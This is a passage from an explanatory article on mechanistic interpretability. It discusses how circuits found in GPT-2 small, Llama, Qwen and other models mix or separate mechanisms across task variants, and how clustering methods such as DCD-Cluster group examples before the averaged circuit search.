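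However, 70% of the mixed circuit's edges are in only one task's circuit (55% in the entity-binding circuit and 15% in the arithmetic circuit). Another 28% are in both and 2% are in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges. It still scores as well on arithmetic as the arithmetic circuit does, so many of the arithmetic circuit's edges must be removable or replaceable. This leaves room for a second mechanism within the same 5% of edges.

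Averaging over an even mix of arithmetic and entity binding examples halves the score of any edge that matters for only one of the tasks. Since this affects both tasks equally, the strongest edges of each stay near the top and aren't removed. Uneven mixtures can also work. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. The mixed circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's own score when IOI made up 30% of the examples, and matched it at 40%.

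They tested ten pairs of tasks with EAP-IG across three models. Every half-and-half circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while the single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 tests. Real patching gave the same pattern for the one pair they tried, and plain EAP gave it for seven of nine pairs. In one of the exceptions, the EAP circuit for arithmetic and entity binding in Llama scored 0.71 on arithmetic but 0.08 on entity binding. So a mixed dataset can also give a circuit that explains only one of the two mechanisms.

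### Variants of one task

Nobody would mix sums and boxes by accident, but the examples of a single task might also use different mechanisms. To look for this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of names or items, the sentence structure or the kind of words. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. If $C_i$ is the circuit for variant $i$, $D_j$ the test prompts of variant $j$, and $f$ faithfulness, the shortfall is

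$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Both circuits are tested on the same prompts, so a variant can't cause a failure just by being harder. A transfer counts as failed if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor estimated by resampling the test prompts.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
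| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Because the pairs share circuits, one poor circuit can cause many failures.

Results are hard to interpret when one circuit works on another's examples but not vice versa. In one set of variants, the prompt lists eight items in eight boxes and asks about one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item scored only 0.27 on questions about the last item, where the last item's own circuit scored 0.93. But the last item's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first item, compared with 0.80 for the first item's own circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may be distinct but overlap. These circuits all have the same number of edges, so circuit size can't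 explain the asymmetry, although it did for rare and common words.

Results for the other positions support the first explanation. The last item's circuit scored at least 0.86 on questions about every other position, but the seven other circuits scored only 0.27 to 0.82 on questions about the last item. The model seems to need something extra for the last item, in addition to most of what it needs for the others.

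Some one-way results may come from a poor circuit instead. For Qwen prompts with two boxes, the circuit found on prompts with a full stop between the two statements scored 0.45 on its own test prompts, while the circuit found on prompts with a comma scored 1.07 on the same prompts. The search probably found a worse circuit for the full-stop prompts, since the model is unlikely to bind items to boxes differently because of a full stop.

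The rule also does not count overshooting as failure. The circuit for lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two, nearly twice the model's effect, and this counts as a successful transfer. The circuit for lists of two fell short on lists of eight, so the pair counts as one-way. If overshooting also counted as failure, the pair would be in the "neither" column.

Of the seven pairs that fail both ways, three compare IOI sentences about named people with sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y", one in each model. Another compares two kinds of IOI sentence in Llama, and the other three involve the last item in a list. The evidence for different mechanisms is strongest for the pair of names and letters in GPT-2 small, where the shortfalls were 27 and 13 percentage points against a noise floor of 4. It is much weaker for the pair of fourth and last items in Qwen, where one of the two shortfalls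 was 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3.

The floor accounts for noise from the choice of test prompts, but not from the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. This second source could matter, because circuits found from two halves of the same variant's data overlapped by only 0.58 on average. The seven pairs overlapped by 0.30 to 0.48, compared with 0.03 for random circuits.

### Several mechanisms on one input

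A model can also use several mechanisms at once. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found three ways that language models look up an item in a list. In the first of two example prompts, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second, Ann is listed second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers took the activation at the end of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the run on the first.

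| What the activation carries | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| A position in the list (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |

In Gemma-2 2B, with lists of 20 entries, position determined the answer almost alone at either end of the list. In the middle, the signal for position was blurred, so position accounted for only about 20% of answers and the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. A formula that adds all three effects matched the model's predictions with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

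This doesn't fully explain the results for entity binding in Qwen. The circuits for the first and last items were the least alike of the eight, with an overlap of 0.41 compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions. They should be similar if the model mostly uses position at both ends of the list. The model may use different edges to find the first and last positions, or it may handle the shorter lists differently.

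### Name order in IOI

Franco and colleagues grouped IOI circuits without deciding beforehand what should separate them. They started with 3,000 sentences, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. For each sentence that the model completed correctly, they traced a circuit with ACC++, which finds the signals that make each head attend where it does. They then calculated the distance between every two circuits (1 minus the Jaccard index) and repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average distance.

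In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order (ABBA or BABA), with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma-2 2B had no sharp split of either kind. Dividing IOI examples by name order in advance, as Haklay and colleagues did, therefore suits GPT-2 small but would miss the main division in Pythia-160M.

The groups also became more distinct as the circuits became more detailed. They were least distinct when a circuit was just a list of heads and MLP blocks, and most distinct when it included edges and the direction of the signal each one carried.

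In GPT-2 small, an important difference was at head (9,9), a name mover head. (The numbers give the layer and the head, counting from zero.) Franco and colleagues took one typical circuit from each group and added up the signals reaching each head. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits, but the signals to head (9,9) at the final "to" had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions. In the BABA sentence, about Jack and Kelly, four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head (9,9) used this information to find the answer. In the ABBA sentence, about Justin and Daniel, the answer comes first, and head (9,9) relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

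The two signals could come from different mechanisms, or they could be two values of the same variable. If the model represents "the answer came first" and "the answer came second" as opposite directions, the signals would have a negative similarity even if one rule produced both. The comparison also uses only one sentence for each order.

Rai and colleagues tested whether IOI circuits in GPT-2 small transfer between variants, using both EAP-IG and real patching. The table gives the faithfulness of the transferred circuit, with the faithfulness of the circuit found on the tested variant in brackets.

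| Found on | Tested on | EAP-IG | Real patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | BABA | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.54 (0.94) |
| BABA | ABBA | 0.55 (0.59) | 0.93 (0.87) |
| Names | Letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.62 (0.90) |
| Letters | Names | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.94) |
| Ordinary sentences | Both names repeated | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.95 (0.92) |
| Both names repeated | Ordinary sentences | 0.55 (0.73) | 0.94 (0.94) |

With either method, the ABBA circuit fails on BABA sentences, but the BABA circuit works about as well on ABBA sentences as the ABBA circuit does. One circuit can therefore cover both name orders, even though the circuits fall into two groups. The circuits for names and letters each fail on the other's examples with either method. The failure in the last row disappears with real patching, so it probably came from errors in the EAP-IG scores.

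Averaging over the two name orders did lower the score on ABBA sentences. Using real patching, a circuit found on ABBA and BABA sentences together scored 0.95 on BABA but only 0.57 on ABBA, although the circuits found on either order alone scored at least 0.87 on ABBA. This may be because edges that help with one order and hurt with the other cancel in the average. The published IOI circuit is also more faithful on BABA sentences. Averaging over both orders caused no such loss in the two larger models, where the tests used EAP-IG.

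### Evidence that one circuit is reused

In an earlier study, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small adapts one circuit to different IOI sentences. They added a short clause saying that Mary was happy, so that both names appear twice before the answer and the rule of dropping the repeated name no longer works. The model's output still favored "Mary", with a logit difference of 2.12 compared with 3.48 on ordinary sentences.

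The circuit they found for the new sentences had the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original edges, plus ten edges from the second "Mary". A third "Mary" required ten more. The edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% for the first variant and 85% for the second. They built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one, which favours a high overlap, but patching the whole model also pointed to the same heads.

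They also found that a circuit can do well on a new variant for the wrong reason. The original circuit had a logit difference of 2.72 on the sentences with two Marys, more than the full model, and its faithfulness rose to 2.59 with three. The test had cut the paths from every name except the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit could detect that John was repeated but not that Mary was, which gave it the right answer. Counting a higher score than the full model's as a successful transfer would hide this kind of error.

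These results are compatible with the groups found by ACC++, because the same heads can receive different signals. Nainani and colleagues compared heads and edges, while Franco and colleagues also compared the signals that travel along the edges. Name order also mattered in the sentences with two Marys, where the model's logit difference was 2.83 if Mary came first and 1.20 if John did.

Franco and colleagues found a similar mixture of reuse and variation across languages. The multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same components for IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language.

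### Grouping examples before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery (DCD), a method between finding one circuit for the whole dataset and finding one for each input. They divide the dataset into $K$ groups of examples that may share a mechanism, then run an ordinary circuit search on each group, averaging scores only within that group. With $K = 1$ this gives a dataset-level circuit, and with as many groups as examples it gives single-input circuits.

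In the earlier made-up example with four edges and four inputs, averaging over all the inputs gave a circuit of A and D. Suppose we put inputs 1 and 2 in one group and inputs 3 and 4 in another. The first group's circuit is then B and C, with means of 0.8 and 0.9, and the second group's is A and D. Grouping recovers B and C, but the first group's circuit still includes B for input 2, where B has no effect.

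DCD can use any way of forming the groups. The version that Rai and colleagues tested, DCD-Cluster, uses the edge scores:

1. Run EAP-IG on each example separately. This gives a list of scores, one per edge, with about a million entries for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
2. For each example, find the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score. Replace the scores of these edges with 1 and all others with 0.
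3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Divide the examples into $K$ groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each example in the group with the nearest centre.
5. Find one circuit per group in the usual way.

Step 2 makes the method less sensitive to the size of the scores, but it also discards their signs. In the made-up example, inputs 2 and 3 both keep A, C and D, so they look identical even though C helps on one and hurts on the other. With two groups, DCD-Cluster would separate input 1 from the rest, and C's effects would still partly cancel in the larger group. Rai and colleagues report similar results without step 2, so it may matter little in practice.

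### Comparison with random splits

Circuits found on different parts of a dataset will differ somewhat even if the division is arbitrary, so Rai and colleagues compared the clusters with random groups of the same sizes.

On datasets that mixed different tasks, DCD-Cluster formed seven clusters each for GPT-2 small and Qwen and 11 for Llama, and every cluster contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2 small, each cluster's circuit was faithful on its own task, either IOI or sequence completion, and scored close to zero on the other. Random groups contained examples of both tasks, so their circuits worked on both.

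Separating variants of one task was harder. For the seven pairs of variants that fail to transfer in either direction, the clusters matched the variants well. All of the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected for random groups. But the clusters produced circuits that clearly covered different variants for only four of the seven pairs, with a weaker pattern for a fifth. Random groups showed a boundary between the variants for two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster's results were not consistently more structured than those from random groups.

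Clusters can also reflect differences that have no effect on transfer. In Llama, 199 of the 200 simplest sequence-completion prompts fell into a single cluster of their own, although the circuit for each of the three kinds of sequence transferred freely to the other two. Rai and colleagues therefore treat a cluster as a hypothesis about the model's mechanisms, to be tested with new prompts.

### The most central circuit in a group

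A researcher can also summarise a group without averaging, by choosing the single-input circuit that is closest to all the others. If $G$ is the set of circuits in the group and $d$ the Jaccard distance, the representative circuit is

$$\hat{C} = \underset{C \in G}{\arg\min} \sum_{C_i \in G} d(C_i, C)$$

Franco and colleagues used this rule to choose the circuits for Jack and Kelly and for Justin and Daniel. In the made-up example, with edges ranked by signed score, the total distance from the other circuits is about 2.67 for input 1's circuit, 2 for input 2's and 1.67 for the circuit that inputs 3 and 4 share, A and D. The shared circuit is the representative because its total is the smallest.

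The representative circuit belongs to a real input, unlike an average or consensus circuit. It therefore can't combine edges from examples that use different mechanisms, and a researcher can read it alongside the sentence it explains. However, it reflects any errors in that input's scores and includes edges that matter only for the input's names or wording.

The most central circuit also may not resemble the others. The neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found for one task share so little that even the most central one would be far from most of the rest. Researchers could detect this by measuring its average distance to the other circuits, but a better test is to run it on the group's other inputs, as Rai and colleagues do when they use such circuits as a baseline for DCD-Cluster.

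### Choosing the number of groups

For the datasets that mixed tasks, Rai and colleagues chose the number of groups, $K$, with the gap statistic. This compares how tightly the examples cluster with how tightly random points spread over the same range would cluster. The method selects the smallest $K$ beyond which there is no clear improvement. Rai and colleagues tried only values from 2 to 20, so the method could not select $K = 1$, the correct answer if every example uses the same mechanism.

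The number of groups also depended on the clustering algorithm. On the mixed dataset for Qwen, four versions of the method produced 7, 8, 12 and 13 groups. On the smaller datasets, which contained two or three variants of one task, the gap statistic gave far too many groups, with a median of ten. Rai and colleagues therefore set $K$ to the number of variants in those tests. The random groups used the same $K$, so the comparison was fair, but a researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know the right number.

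There may be no correct number of clusters if the examples differ gradually. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a model combines three ways of looking up an item in a list, in proportions that depend on the item's position. In both larger models, DCD-Cluster mostly separated questions about the first and last items from the rest, and spread the middle positions over several clusters. K-means must put each example in exactly one cluster, so it can't represent an example that depends on two mechanisms.

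### Placing a new input

To explain a new input with one of the group circuits, a researcher has to decide which group the input belongs to. Rai and colleagues leave this problem open. One solution is to score the edges on the new input and find the nearest cluster. This requires the same EAP-IG run as finding a single-input circuit, so it saves no computing time, but the group's circuit is based on many examples and should be less noisy.

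A second option is to run every group's circuit on the input and choose the most faithful one. As with Best-of-N, the chosen circuit may match the model's output by luck. Rai and colleagues calculate such a best score, but only to check that the circuits together cover the test examples. If the groups correspond to something visible in the text, such as name order in GPT-2 small, the researcher can assign the input to a group by reading it, but only if the input resembles the dataset.

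### Groups created by noise

Clustering uses the scores before averaging, when they are noisiest. K-means returns the requested number of groups even if the examples differ only by noise, and those groups can look convincing. Suppose an edge has the same true effect on every input, and its measured scores vary around that effect with normally distributed error. If we split the inputs into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half, the two group averages will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations of the error. Collecting more inputs won't reduce this difference, because we grouped the inputs by their noise.

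Differences between the edge sets of two clusters are weak evidence of different mechanisms. To show that the mechanisms differ, the circuits must also behave differently on inputs not used to form the clusters, and they must differ by more than circuits from random groups do. Rai and colleagues test their circuits on held-out examples for this reason. Smaller groups also give noisier averages. If 600 examples are split into seven equal groups, the random error in each group's average is about 2.6 times as large as in the average over all 600.

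Some errors are consistent within one kind of input, so held-out examples of the same kind won't expose them. If EAP-IG underestimates an edge only in sentences with a certain wording, those sentences may form their own cluster with a different circuit, even though the model processes them like the others. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP ranked components differently on the same input, with an average correlation of only 0.36, so clusters based on the two methods could also differ. Repeating the grouping with a second method would show which clusters depend on the choice of method. For a small model, actual patching on a few examples from each cluster would show whether the difference in scores is real.
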